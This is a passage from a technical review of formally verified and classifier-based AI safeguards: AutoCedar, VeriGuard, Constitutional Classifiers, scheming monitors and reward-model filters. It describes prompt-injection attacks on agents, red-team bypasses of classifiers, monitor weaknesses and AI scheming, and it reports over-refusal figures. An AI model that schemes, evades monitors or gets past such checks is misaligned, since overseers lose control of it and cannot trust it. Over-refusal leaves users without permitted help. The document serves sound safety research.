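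The model next determines how the sentences combine. "The producer may also download any track" could add a second way to get permission, or it could narrow the first so that a band member must also be the producer. The wording suggests that it adds a second way. The embargo restricts everyone. If the document doesn't make clear whether a list of permitted cases is complete, AutoCedar refers the question to the reviewer.

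Finally, the model writes each requirement as a one-line condition in Cedar. Software discards conditions that can't be right, such as one that no request could meet or one that every request meets. The reviewer sees each remaining condition in plain English next to its source sentence and approves or rejects it.

### Floors, ceilings and the missing embargo

Ordinary software calculates floors and ceilings from the approved conditions. A floor is a set of requests that the policy must allow, and a ceiling is a limit on what it may allow. Each way of getting permission produces one floor, which combines its own conditions with every restriction on that action. If the list of permitted cases is complete, the ceiling is all the floors together. If the list is open, only the restrictions act as ceilings, and the policy may allow or deny whatever the document leaves undecided.

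For downloads, let *b* mean that the user is in the album's band, *p* that the user is a producer, and *e* that the track is under embargo. The calculation gives

- a floor for band members: *b* ∧ ¬*e*
- a floor for producers: *p* ∧ ¬*e*
- a ceiling: (*b* ∨ *p*) ∧ ¬*e*

To state the general condition, write allow(*P*) for the set of all requests that a policy *P* allows. For each kind of request *q*, such as users downloading tracks, let *L<sub>q</sub>* be the requests that fall within at least one floor and *U<sub>q</sub>* those that fall within every ceiling. The policy meets the target if, for every *q*,

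*L<sub>q</sub>* ⊆ allow(*P*) ∩ *q* ⊆ *U<sub>q</sub>*.

The left inclusion means that the policy allows everything it must allow, and the right inclusion means that it allows nothing that is forbidden. When the list of permitted cases is complete, *L<sub>q</sub>* equals *U<sub>q</sub>*, so only one set of decisions is acceptable.

Cedar's own verifier turns each inclusion into a logical formula and passes it to a solver. The solver either finds a request that breaks the inclusion or proves that no request the schema can describe will break it.

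The model's first policy for the album passed every check. To show a failure, Vatsa and colleagues deleted its embargo rule by hand, so that the policy allowed any download with *b* ∨ *p*. Checking the ceiling then means searching for a request that satisfies

(*b* ∨ *p*) ∧ ¬[(*b* ∨ *p*) ∧ ¬*e*],

which simplifies to (*b* ∨ *p*) ∧ *e*. The solver returned such a request, in which a producer from outside the band downloads a track under embargo. With the embargo rule back in place, the formula contradicts itself, and the check passes. The floors couldn't have exposed this mistake, because deleting a prohibition never makes a policy deny more.

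When a check fails, AutoCedar sends the model the failed check, the counterexample, and an instruction to tighten or loosen the policy. The target stays fixed, so the model can't pass the checks by weakening it. In a run on the requirements for a conference-management system, the first policy stopped reviewers from reading reviews they had submitted. The model loosened it, and the second version passed all 79 checks. After 20 failed attempts, AutoCedar stops and returns no policy.

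AutoCedar does not need the repair loop when it has calculated the target itself, because each floor is a small Cedar permission and all the floors combined always meet that target. The model's search is needed only for targets from elsewhere, which may include looser demands, such as that at least one request of some kind must succeed. So for an organisation that starts from a written document, the difficult part is finished before the model writes any policy.

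### Results with a target and without one

Vatsa and colleagues tested the repair loop alone on CedarBench, their set of 221 tasks, each with a ready-made schema and target. Of these, 79 are variations on official Cedar examples, and the other 142 cover situations such as delegated access and emergency overrides. Both GPT-5.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 eventually produced a passing policy for every task. GPT-5.5 needed 1.7 attempts on average and cost about 4 cents per task, while Haiku 4.5 needed 2.5 attempts and cost about 2 cents.

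An experiment on 100 of the tasks separated the contributions of the target and the feedback:

| What GPT-5.5 received | Tasks passed | Average violations at the end | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement and schema, one attempt | 85 | 15.58 | $1.42 |
| The same plus the target, one attempt | 84 | 0.27 | $1.62 |
| Repeated attempts with the verifier's raw output | 94 | 0.10 | $5.73 |
| Repeated attempts with AutoCedar's repair instructions | 100 | 0.00 | $5.83 |

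Giving the model the target didn't raise the number of passes, but it brought the failed policies much closer to passing. Repeated attempts then fixed most of them. The rise from 94 to 100 is weaker evidence that the repair instructions helped, because it comes from six tasks in a single run.

CedarBench supplies the target, so it can't show whether a target is right. Two further experiments compared AutoCedar's full process with direct generation, in which the same model, GPT-6-Luna, wrote a policy without a target.

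The first used existing requirements documents for course registration, conference management and health records. The researchers derived 316 access requests from another group's annotations of these documents and worked out the correct decision for each.

| Document | Requests | Expressible with AutoCedar's schema | Decided correctly | Expressible with the direct schema | Decided correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
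| Course registration | 67 | 58 | 58 | 47 | 42 |
| Conference management | 41 | 31 | 31 | 17 | 16 |
| Health records | 208 | 181 | 179 | 189 | 51 |
| Total | 316 | 270 | 268 | 253 | 109 |

The health-records document accounts for most of the difference. For that document, direct generation produced a schema with broad actions and generic objects, which could express more requests but lost distinctions that the requirements depend on. On the other two documents, direct generation correctly decided 58 of the 64 requests it could express, so its main weakness was that its schemas could not express some requests. AutoCedar's schemas also could not express 46 requests, though some came from sentences about workflow that may not belong in an access policy.

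For the second experiment, Vatsa and colleagues built 200 cases, each from a formal specification. They compiled the specification into a reference policy and had a language model rewrite the specification as an English requirement. Each method then received the English requirement and the correct schema. AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the same requests as the reference policy in 178 cases, compared with 132 for direct generation.

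### Nineteen policies that were proved and wrong

AutoCedar completed 197 of the 200 cases, and every completed policy came with a proof that it met its target. Nineteen of these policies still differed from the reference policy, in each case because the target was wrong. In 16 cases a floor included requests that the reference policy denies, in two the ceiling excluded requests that the reference policy allows, and one target had both errors.

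Of these 19 errors, 17 were dangerous because the proof established that the policy grants access it should have refused. The verifier would have rejected even the reference policy in all 19 cases, and in the 17 dangerous ones AutoCedar would have instructed the model to loosen that policy.

No improvement to the verifier can remove this kind of error, because its verdict depends only on the policy and the target. Suppose two record labels approve identical targets that let any producer download any album. The first label intended this, but the second intended to let only an album's own producer download it. If both submit the same policy and it matches the target, the verifier must certify it for both labels, even though it is wrong for the second. Distinguishing the two cases would require another formal statement of what each label wants, which could also be wrong. The researchers had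 such a statement only because they wrote the formal version before the English one, whereas an organisation normally has only the English.

The album example has this problem, because its condition for band members checks that the user belongs to this album's band, while its condition for producers checks only that the user is a producer. The model acting as reviewer approved the producer condition, and the policy passed all seven of its checks. Vatsa and colleagues later use the same example to show how a reviewer can correct a target. Only the producer condition and the vocabulary it needs require approval again. Corrections therefore take little work, but somebody must first notice that one is needed.

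Some mistakes also fall outside the target, because AutoCedar creates floors and ceilings only for actions that the document permits or restricts. If the app's schema included an action for deleting tracks and the model's policy let everyone use it, no check would fail, even though the musician's second sentence denies everything she didn't describe.

The rate of about one in ten could easily be higher in practice, because English that a model generates from a formal specification is more explicit than most real documents. Human reviewers might do better than models, but Vatsa and colleagues have not yet measured this. In their study, 14 people compared policies from the two methods and preferred AutoCedar's in 82 of 98 answers, but choosing the better of two policies is easier than finding the flaw in a single condition that looks reasonable.

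Errors in targets can also spread to models trained on them. Zhou and colleagues used AutoCedar's targets to train small language models to write Cedar without a verifier. A model with 9 billion parameters went from writing correct policies in 3% of test cases to 47%, well above GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. But the study counted a policy as correct if it met a target AutoCedar generated. If that target were wrong, training would reward the model for the same mistake, and the test would count a correct policy as a failure.

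### Facts that a single request doesn't contain

Cedar allows or denies each request based on the user, the action, the object, and the context, such as the time or the network. It does not keep track of earlier requests. A rule about the order of events, such as "never ship before payment", therefore works only if other software records the payment and includes it in the context.

The same applies to a limit of ten downloads an hour. The application must count the downloads and include the number in each request. AutoCedar checks only that the condition includes the counter and the threshold. If the application fails to increase the counter, the policy will allow the eleventh download and every one after it, and the proof will still be valid. An engineer who needs rules about sequences must combine Cedar with a component that keeps a history, and the proof doesn't cover that component.

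### VeriGuard and its generated constraints

General program code can express more than Cedar, but proving things about it is harder. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) presents a system from Google that generates monitors as Python functions. One language-model component turns a request such as "the agent cannot send emails to non-company addresses" into a function that allows or denies an action. Another writes the constraints that the function must satisfy.

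The constraints form a contract, which computer scientists write as a Hoare triple:

{*C*<sub>pre</sub>} *p* {*C*<sub>post</sub>}

It means that if the conditions *C*<sub>pre</sub> hold before the function *p* runs, the conditions *C*<sub>post</sub> hold when it finishes. For the email rule, *C*<sub>pre</sub> might be that the input contains a list of addresses, and *C*<sub>post</sub> might be that the function returns "deny" whenever any address is outside the company.

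VeriGuard refines the function in three stages. First, a model lists ambiguities in the request, and the user resolves them. Then a model writes tests, and another revises the code until it passes. Finally, Nagini, a verifier for Python, tries to prove that the code meets the contract. If the proof fails, the code is revised again.

Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks such as instructions hidden in a tool's output or planted in the agent's memory. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded in 50% to 64% of cases, depending on the model. With VeriGuard, none succeeded. However, none succeeded against a simpler monitor either, a language model that received the same information and judged directly whether the agent was breaking the policy. The two differed in how many of the agent's proper tasks still got done:

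| Agent's model | Tasks completed without attacks | With attacks and the model judge | With attacks and VeriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.7% | 40.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.5% | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.1% | 44.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.8% | 68.3% | 85.1% |

It isn't clear that the proofs produced this advantage, because when the researchers added VeriGuard's stages one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before they added formal verification. Task completion depended heavily on how the system responded to a violation. Ending the task reduced completion to 0%, while blocking only the offending tool call and asking the agent for a new plan raised it to 63% and kept the attack success rate at or near zero.

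VeriGuard made no mistakes with any of three models on a test of access to intensive-care databases. On a test of rules for web agents, it caught 99% to 100% of violations, but 5% to 9% of its refusals blocked permitted actions. AGrail, a monitor that relies on a language model's judgement instead of a proof, was slightly more accurate on the web-agent test, at 98.4% compared with VeriGuard's 95.1% to 97.2%.

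Wrong refusals are possible because the proof covers only the step from the function's inputs to its verdict. At run time, a language model reads the agent's text and fills in those inputs. If it overlooks one of three recipients, a correct function can also approve an email it should have refused. This model is a labeler, and its errors can undermine the guarantee just as the labeler's errors can in TRAC.

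VeriGuard's constraints are less protected than AutoCedar's target. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the proof is sound only if the user checks that the generated constraints express what they meant. When no user is available, VeriGuard chooses the most plausible reading of each ambiguity itself. If a proof fails, it may also revise the constraints instead of the code. If both the function and the constraints cover only the "To" field of an email and ignore blind copies, Nagini will prove the contract and the agent can send blind copies to anyone. AutoCedar could make the same mistake, but its reviewer would at least approve a fixed condition shown next to the sentence it came from.

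### Cheaper proofs and the price of a target

Proving properties of ordinary software used to take too much effort for most projects, which would have limited monitors with proofs to restricted languages like Cedar. This is changing quickly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, work that had historically taken experts years.

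According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the proofs came to about 180 million lines. A typical compiled program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. Nobody has to read the proofs, because a proof checker rejects any invalid one. For this reason, Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, called proof writing one of the best uses of language models.

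These proofs needed very little new specification. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the property as normal termination without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, for inputs below 64 megabytes. The same target suits every program because hardly anyone wants a library to crash. The project could also automatically convert existing fuzz tests, which bombard a program with random inputs, into formal specifications. The proofs hold only for a model of the machine, and OpenNET lists threads, dynamic linking and faulty hardware among their omissions.

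Access rules have no universal target of this kind. A program can give a patient's record to the wrong person and still run normally. Vatsa and colleagues point out that a memory error can be detected when it crashes the program, while "user A can read user B's record" is a fault only if somebody decided that A shouldn't. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) likewise describes logic bugs as conflicts with a program's implicit rules that rarely cause the failures automated tools detect.

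Tolmach and Klaus (2026), whose company sells verification, conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications and models. Mathematics has the same problem. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI did not state the theorem claimed in the accompanying paper. That is 13%, close to AutoCedar's one in ten, even though mathematicians usually state their aims far more precisely than organisations do in their access policies.

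Cheaper proofs will probably help systems like VeriGuard, whose verifier can't yet handle some complex properties of Python code. They will do little for AutoCedar, which already writes and proves a typical benchmark policy for a few cents. Its main burden is on the reviewer's attention. The health-records document contains 368 sentences about access, so a person who spent one minute comparing each with its formal condition would need about six hours. Most of the conditions would be correct, and people can be bad at finding the occasional error in that kind of review, as when testers approved dangerous commands in Claude Code.

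## Classifiers trained on machine-written examples

Anthropic uses trained classifiers to enforce rules that can't be written as conditions in Cedar, such as a rule against helping someone make a chemical weapon. Cedar can express a rule about who may read a medical record because the user, the record and the action all have names in the software. The subject of chemical weapons may come up in any language, inside a story or a piece of code, and much of the chemistry is also in textbooks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how to train such classifiers from a written list, using examples that a language model generates.

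### From a written list to a classifier

Sharma and colleagues call the list a constitution. Their constitution for chemical weapons has a forbidden half, which covers acquiring, producing and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals, and a permitted half, which includes school chemistry and common medicines. The permitted half also contains harmful requests on other subjects, such as counterfeiting money, because this classifier has to detect only chemical weapons. Some permitted entries, such as "purification of natural gas", reuse words from the forbidden half, presumably so that the classifier doesn't learn to react to "purification" alone.

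The list becomes a classifier in five steps:

1. A language model that has had no training to refuse harmful requests writes questions on every subject in the list, then harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. Software varies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying disguises known from earlier attacks.
4. A language model invents further attacks from descriptions of known ones.
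5. The researchers add harmless text from contractors and train the classifiers on the whole collection.

Each example gets its label from the instruction that produced it, so nobody has to label examples by hand. When the list changes, the developers can repeat the steps to get a new classifier. Sharma and colleagues did this, first with a list covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and later with the chemical list.

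People still write the list of permitted and forbidden content, choose the variations and set the threshold for blocking. The permitted half needs as much care as the forbidden half, because classifiers trained without it were less robust. Detection at a fixed false alarm rate generally improved with larger classifiers, more generated data and more kinds of variation.

### Scoring an unfinished answer

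The system uses an input classifier, which checks the user's message, and an output classifier, which checks the answer as the model writes it. A chatbot shows its text as it goes, so a check at the end would come too late.

Suppose an answer has *T* tokens (words or pieces of words), and let *y* be 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. After each token *t*, the output classifier estimates *p<sub>t</sub>*, the probability that the complete answer will turn out to be harmful. If *p<sub>t</sub>* exceeds the threshold, the system stops the answer. Training minimises

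λ · *L*<sub>text</sub> + Σ<sub>*t*=1…*T*</sub> BCE(*y*, *p<sub>t</sub>*).

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is small when *p<sub>t</sub>* is close to *y*. The first term, weighted by λ, keeps the classifier good at predicting the next token, which helps prevent it from overfitting the examples.

A single high score stops an answer permanently, even if the later scores would have been low. Sharma and colleagues therefore gradually replaced *p<sub>t</sub>* with the highest score so far during training. Using the highest score from the start could make training unstable, because the classifier would learn from only one position at a time.

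A streaming classifier can also detect harm correctly but too late. To measure this, the researchers took 10,000 answers to attack prompts, of which the system blocked 96.7%. They then took each answer that the output classifier had stopped and cut it where the classifier's score crossed the threshold. In 117 cases, a language model judged that the text visible before the cut was already harmful.

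The training formula has another weakness. If two answers share a harmless opening and only one becomes harmful later, the formula pushes the score for the opening towards 0.5, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which describes the successor system, changed the formula to avoid this. They average the raw scores over 16 tokens and give each position the weight

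*w<sub>t</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>t</sub>*/τ) / Σ<sub>*s*</sub> exp(*z<sub>s</sub>*/τ),

where *z<sub>t</sub>* is the averaged raw score, positive if harm is likely and negative if it isn't, and τ is a constant that they set to 1. A position with a score of 3 then counts about 1,100 times as much as one with a score of −4. A low score on the harmless opening costs almost nothing, even if the answer later becomes harmful, while a high score anywhere in a harmless answer costs a lot.

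### The 2025 results

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions, whose results are easy to confuse.

| | Prototype | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the list | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Test | About 183 active red-teamers, for an estimated 4,720 hours | Automated attack prompts |
| Result | No attack report answered all ten target questions | Successful attacks fell from 86% to under 5% |
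| Refusals of ordinary traffic | About 44% | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
| Added computing cost | Not reported | 23.7% |

Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, could earn up to $15,000 for a "universal" attack on the prototype, meaning one that works on nearly all questions in a field. None of their 113 reports showed answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. Many of the highest-scoring reports exploited the automated grading more than the classifiers.

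This is good evidence about the prototype, but the prototype refused 44% of ordinary traffic, so it wasn't usable. The updated version was usable, but its results come from automated tests. Some of these tests used kinds of disguise absent from the training data, which makes the results more convincing. However, the researchers used the attack prompts to choose the blocking thresholds, so the results may be slightly optimistic. Neither test therefore shows that a usable system can withstand determined human attackers.

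The 0.38-percentage-point increase corresponds to about 19 of the 5,000 sampled conversations. Refusals rose more for questions about chemistry. With the broader weapons list, the updated method refused about 1.74% of traffic.

Sharma and colleagues focus on universal attacks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a non-expert needs correct help with most of them. In their simplified model, a step succeeds with probability 0.95 if the attacker has a fully detailed answer and 0.5 if the answer has half the detail. If 20 of 50 steps have only half the detail, the chance of completing all 50 falls by a factor of (0.95/0.5)²⁰, or about 380,000. In the model, though, one failed step ends the whole attempt, whereas a real person could ask again.

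### What the successor system changed

The 2025 design scored questions and answers separately. Later red-teaming showed that this was a weakness, because some answers look harmless to a classifier that doesn't receive the question. Getting around the classifiers often made the guarded model less capable. Two such attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. But the difference between the two suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

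Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the question. It needed 50% more compute, so they first screened all exchanges with a classifier that needed less compute and passed on only those it flagged, about 10% of traffic.

In the final system, the first check is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model already computes while writing. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate small model. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the final score weights the probe and the classifier almost equally.

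| System | Computing cost relative to the 2025 design | Attack attempts | Serious bypasses found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Cheaper classifier first | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe first | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

A serious bypass got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The fall in cost is large, and it is well supported because it follows mostly from how much traffic each part has to process.

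The other improvements are less certain. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but in their own measurements the older design had a rate of only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The final system's bypass rate is also imprecise, because it is based on a single bypass in 198,000 attempts. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.028 per thousand attempts, above the 0.019 measured for the oldest design.

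Still, people spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, and none found a universal attack. The system also used little compute and rarely refused ordinary requests. These results fill much of the gap left by the 2025 tests. However, according to a footnote about the system that first runs the classifier that uses less compute, participants in the paid programme found no attack that got detailed answers to all its questions, but experts working outside the programme did find universal attacks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

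Hours of human effort are also becoming a weaker measure of robustness. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that an automated red-teaming system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons, across eight questions and three generations of its biological-weapons classifiers. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the human programmes had run for weeks or months. These comparisons rank attacks against each other, so they don't show how often an attack succeeded completely. But they suggest that a classifier can withstand thousands of hours of human attacks and still have weaknesses that an automated system would find in two days.

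### Rewriting the list for a deployed model

Anthropic had to retrain its safeguards quickly after releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Within days of the release, the US government imposed export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier, finished in under three weeks, that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

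According to Anthropic, the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work, which weaker models could also do. The classifiers blocked such work because the company deliberately sets them to stop many requests that are probably harmless. With this safety margin, a small bypass may let through only the harmless requests within it. The company also says that making any model fully resistant to such attacks is probably impossible.

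The biology classifier changed in the opposite direction. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic then rewrote the list with expert advice to describe harmless uses in detail, and generated new training data from it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that blocked biology requests fell by about 85% and that the new classifier still generally detects harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no miss rate. A more lenient threshold would also reduce blocking, so the 85% drop alone doesn't show that the new classifier is better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

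When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, a less capable model answers instead. This makes false alarms less disruptive for most users, but *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because of refusals and switches to the other model. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the switching rate was 100%.

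### Monitors tuned on synthetic agent records

The same approach can produce monitors for agents that detect hidden intentions as well as forbidden content. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026) studied monitors for scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend while appearing to cooperate. Real examples are rare, so the researchers generated records of agents from a written definition of scheming.

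Two methods, STRIDE and Gloom, each produced 1,000 records, half of them containing scheming. In STRIDE, a model writes a whole record at once, and another model rates its realism so that the first can improve it. In Gloom, one model plays an agent with a hidden goal while a second simulates the agent's tools.

If the model that filters these examples can't recognise subtle scheming, it will discard the examples a monitor most needs. Storf and colleagues therefore gave the filter the agent's instructions, so that it only had to check that the record matched them.

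Each monitor was a language model with a prompt. It received the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's private reasoning, and gave the record a suspicion score from 1 to 10. To find a good combination of model and prompt, the researchers began by trying 15 prompts with each of three models.

The test used 7,500 records of agents running real code in isolated environments. Half the records came from agents with a secret harmful task, and programs checked whether each of these agents had completed it. The researchers left out the 49% of harmful attempts that failed, so the test did not measure how well the monitors detect failed attempts.

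Storf and colleagues scored each monitor by the share of scheming records it caught, averaged over false alarm rates from 0% to 20%. A perfect monitor scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.1. The combination that did best on the Gloom records scored 0.853 on the test, and the one that did best on the STRIDE records scored 0.866. Prompts that ranked higher on the synthetic records also generally did better on the test, so the synthetic records were informative about more realistic cases.

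More elaborate tuning added little. The researchers revised prompts by hand after studying the errors, and also used programs that rewrite prompts automatically. Both methods helped when they started from a minimal prompt. When they started from the best of the 15 prompts, test performance generally stayed flat or fell, apparently because the tuning had begun to fit quirks of the synthetic records. The one significant improvement came from revising a prompt by hand on the STRIDE records. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the automatic programs, which ran on a small budget and could not optimise the score the researchers used to compare the monitors.

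Training a model's parameters might have done better than changing its prompt. The researchers could not test this on the leading commercial models because the companies' content screening rejected the scheming records as training data. Instead, they ran a small pilot on the open model Kimi K2.6, with a single training set-up. Choosing the best prompt raised the model's score by 0.19, and neither further prompt tuning nor training on the 2,000 records improved on that significantly.

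To test whether the limit arises because synthetic records differ too much from realistic ones, Storf and colleagues tuned a monitor on 1,000 separate records from the test environments themselves. It scored only 0.81. Their tuning was limited, but the result suggests that better imitation of real records wouldn't be enough. A record of actions may contain too little evidence of intent. This could also explain why Sharma and colleagues kept getting better results with more data, since instructions for making a weapon are visible in the text.

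The scores also make the monitors look more practical than they are. Because scheming is rare, most of the false alarm rates that the scores cover would produce far too many alerts for people to review.

### Why these monitors have no proof

AutoCedar's verifier could search for a request that violated the target because the target was a formula. A constitution is a list of English phrases, so no solver can search for a counterexample to "explains how to purify a restricted chemical". Testing can give a statistical bound on the miss rate, but that bound depends on conditions that attackers can break, as does Ray's certificate.

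The generated examples cover only the subjects somebody listed, the disguises somebody described, and what the generating model can write, and they contain that model's mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues suggest making the training data more like real traffic, but more examples would not have fixed every weakness. The 2025 output classifier never received the user's question, so it missed an answer that made sense only alongside the question.

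Developers can look for gaps in the list by examining real use. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude assesses each conversation for misuse after answering. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the most urgent ones. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, which may be wrong. But the assessments also revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, and Anthropic has used them to improve its other classifiers.

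Defenders of trained classifiers can reply that nobody could formalise these rules anyway. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. A formula that banned work with toxins and pathogens would ban both the drug research and the vaccine production. One that banned only "meaningful help with a weapon" would need a fallible judge to decide what counts. For such rules, the realistic alternatives to a trained classifier are other fallible methods, such as keyword filters or a general language model with a prompt.

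This is convincing for judgements about content, but some important failures have had other causes. During the 2025 red-teaming, one report seemed to contain a universal attack until Sharma and colleagues found a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company's bioweapon classifiers did not run on those chats for 11 months.

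"Show nothing after a flag" is a rule about the order of events, as simple as Schneider's rule about reading files and sending messages. "Send no request to the model without a classifier attached" is a condition on the system's configuration. Engineers could check both with the formal methods described earlier, but this would not prove that the classifier's judgements are correct.

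## Reward models used as filters

Anthropic's weapons classifiers learned from examples labelled harmful or harmless. For many other qualities, people find it easier to compare two answers than to label one. A reward model learns from such comparisons to score an answer to a given prompt. Developers mainly use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce answers that score higher. A reward model can also serve as a monitor, either by rejecting every answer that scores below a threshold or by picking the highest-scoring of several answers. The two uses conflict because a reward model's scores become less reliable for checking a language model that was trained on them.

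### From comparisons to a score

The standard method, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) describe in *RewardBench 2*, uses the Bradley-Terry model of preferences from 1952. If *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score of answer *y* to prompt *x*, the predicted probability that a judge prefers *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y*<sub>2</sub> is

exp(*r*(*x*, *y*<sub>1</sub>)) / [exp(*r*(*x*, *y*<sub>1</sub>)) + exp(*r*(*x*, *y*<sub>2</sub>))].

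Training minimises the average, over all comparisons, of the loss

ln(1 + exp(*r*(*x*, *y*<sub>rejected</sub>) − *r*(*x*, *y*<sub>chosen</sub>))).

If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, the predicted probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training raises its score relative to the rejected answer's.

This loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Adding 100 points to the score of every answer about chemistry would leave it unchanged, so nothing in the loss makes a score of 1.5 mean the same for chemistry as for cooking. Anyone who rejects answers below a fixed threshold therefore has to check that threshold on labelled cases from many subjects. Picking the best of several answers to one prompt avoids this problem, but it always returns an answer, even if all of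 them are harmful.

*Safe RLHF* (2023) describes a method with two models, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. With a single score, a very helpful answer could make up for being dangerous. The cost model learns from comparisons of which answer is more harmful, and also from a label for each answer. As *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) sets out, the labels add the term

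−ln σ(*s* · *c*(*x*, *y*)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>),

for each answer. Here *c* is the cost, and *s* is 1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. This term pushes unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it, which gives a filter a natural threshold.

According to *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), Safe RLHF training seeks the highest average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit *d*. The algorithm maximises *r* − λ(*c* − *d*), where *r* is the reward and *c* is the cost, and adjusts the weight λ during training. A limit on the average is weaker than a filter, which would reject an answer with a cost of 9 even if nine others with a cost of −1 brought the average to zero. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) reports that one later method replaces the limit on the average with a high-confidence safety guarantee. The paper's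 own method leaves the language model unchanged and applies the tradeoff between reward and cost while the model is writing.

### How strongly a filter selects

A filter changes how likely each answer is to reach the user. The usual measure of this change is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measured in nats. It is the natural logarithm of the factor by which each answer's probability has changed, averaged over the answers delivered.

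Suppose an answer passes a threshold filter with probability *p*, and the system keeps generating answers until one passes. Every answer that can pass becomes 1/*p* times as likely as before, so the divergence from the original distribution is ln(1/*p*). If the filter passes 10% of answers, the divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, and the system needs ten attempts on average to produce each answer.

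Best-of-*n* sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of *n* answers, shifts the model's output distribution by a KL divergence of at most ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Many papers treated this formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability. Selection can at most double the probability of the better answer, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, however large *n* becomes. The formula is nearly exact when the same answer is unlikely to come up twice, as with long texts.

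| Filter | Divergence in nats | Largest factor by which any answer's probability can grow |
|---|---|---|
| Passes 99% of answers | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| Passes 10% of answers | 2.3 | 10 |
| Best of 16 | at most 1.8 | 16 |
| Best of 1,000 | at most 5.9 | 1,000 |

The share of answers a filter passes limits the damage its mistakes can do. If one answer in a million has a serious flaw that the reward model scores highly, a filter that passes 10% of answers can raise the rate to at most one in 100,000. Training on the same score has no such limit and could make the model produce the flaw regularly.

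The limit applies only if the attempts are independent. An agent that gets a reason for each refusal, as Claude Code's agent does, can use those reasons to find an action that passes, so the pass rate no longer measures how strongly the filter selects.

### When more selection makes answers worse

A reward model's score only approximates what people want, so strong selection can favour answers that score well without being good. This is an example of Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's choices between pairs of answers. They then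 optimised answers for the small models' scores and tracked how the large model's scores changed.

The large model's score first rose and then fell. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the results:

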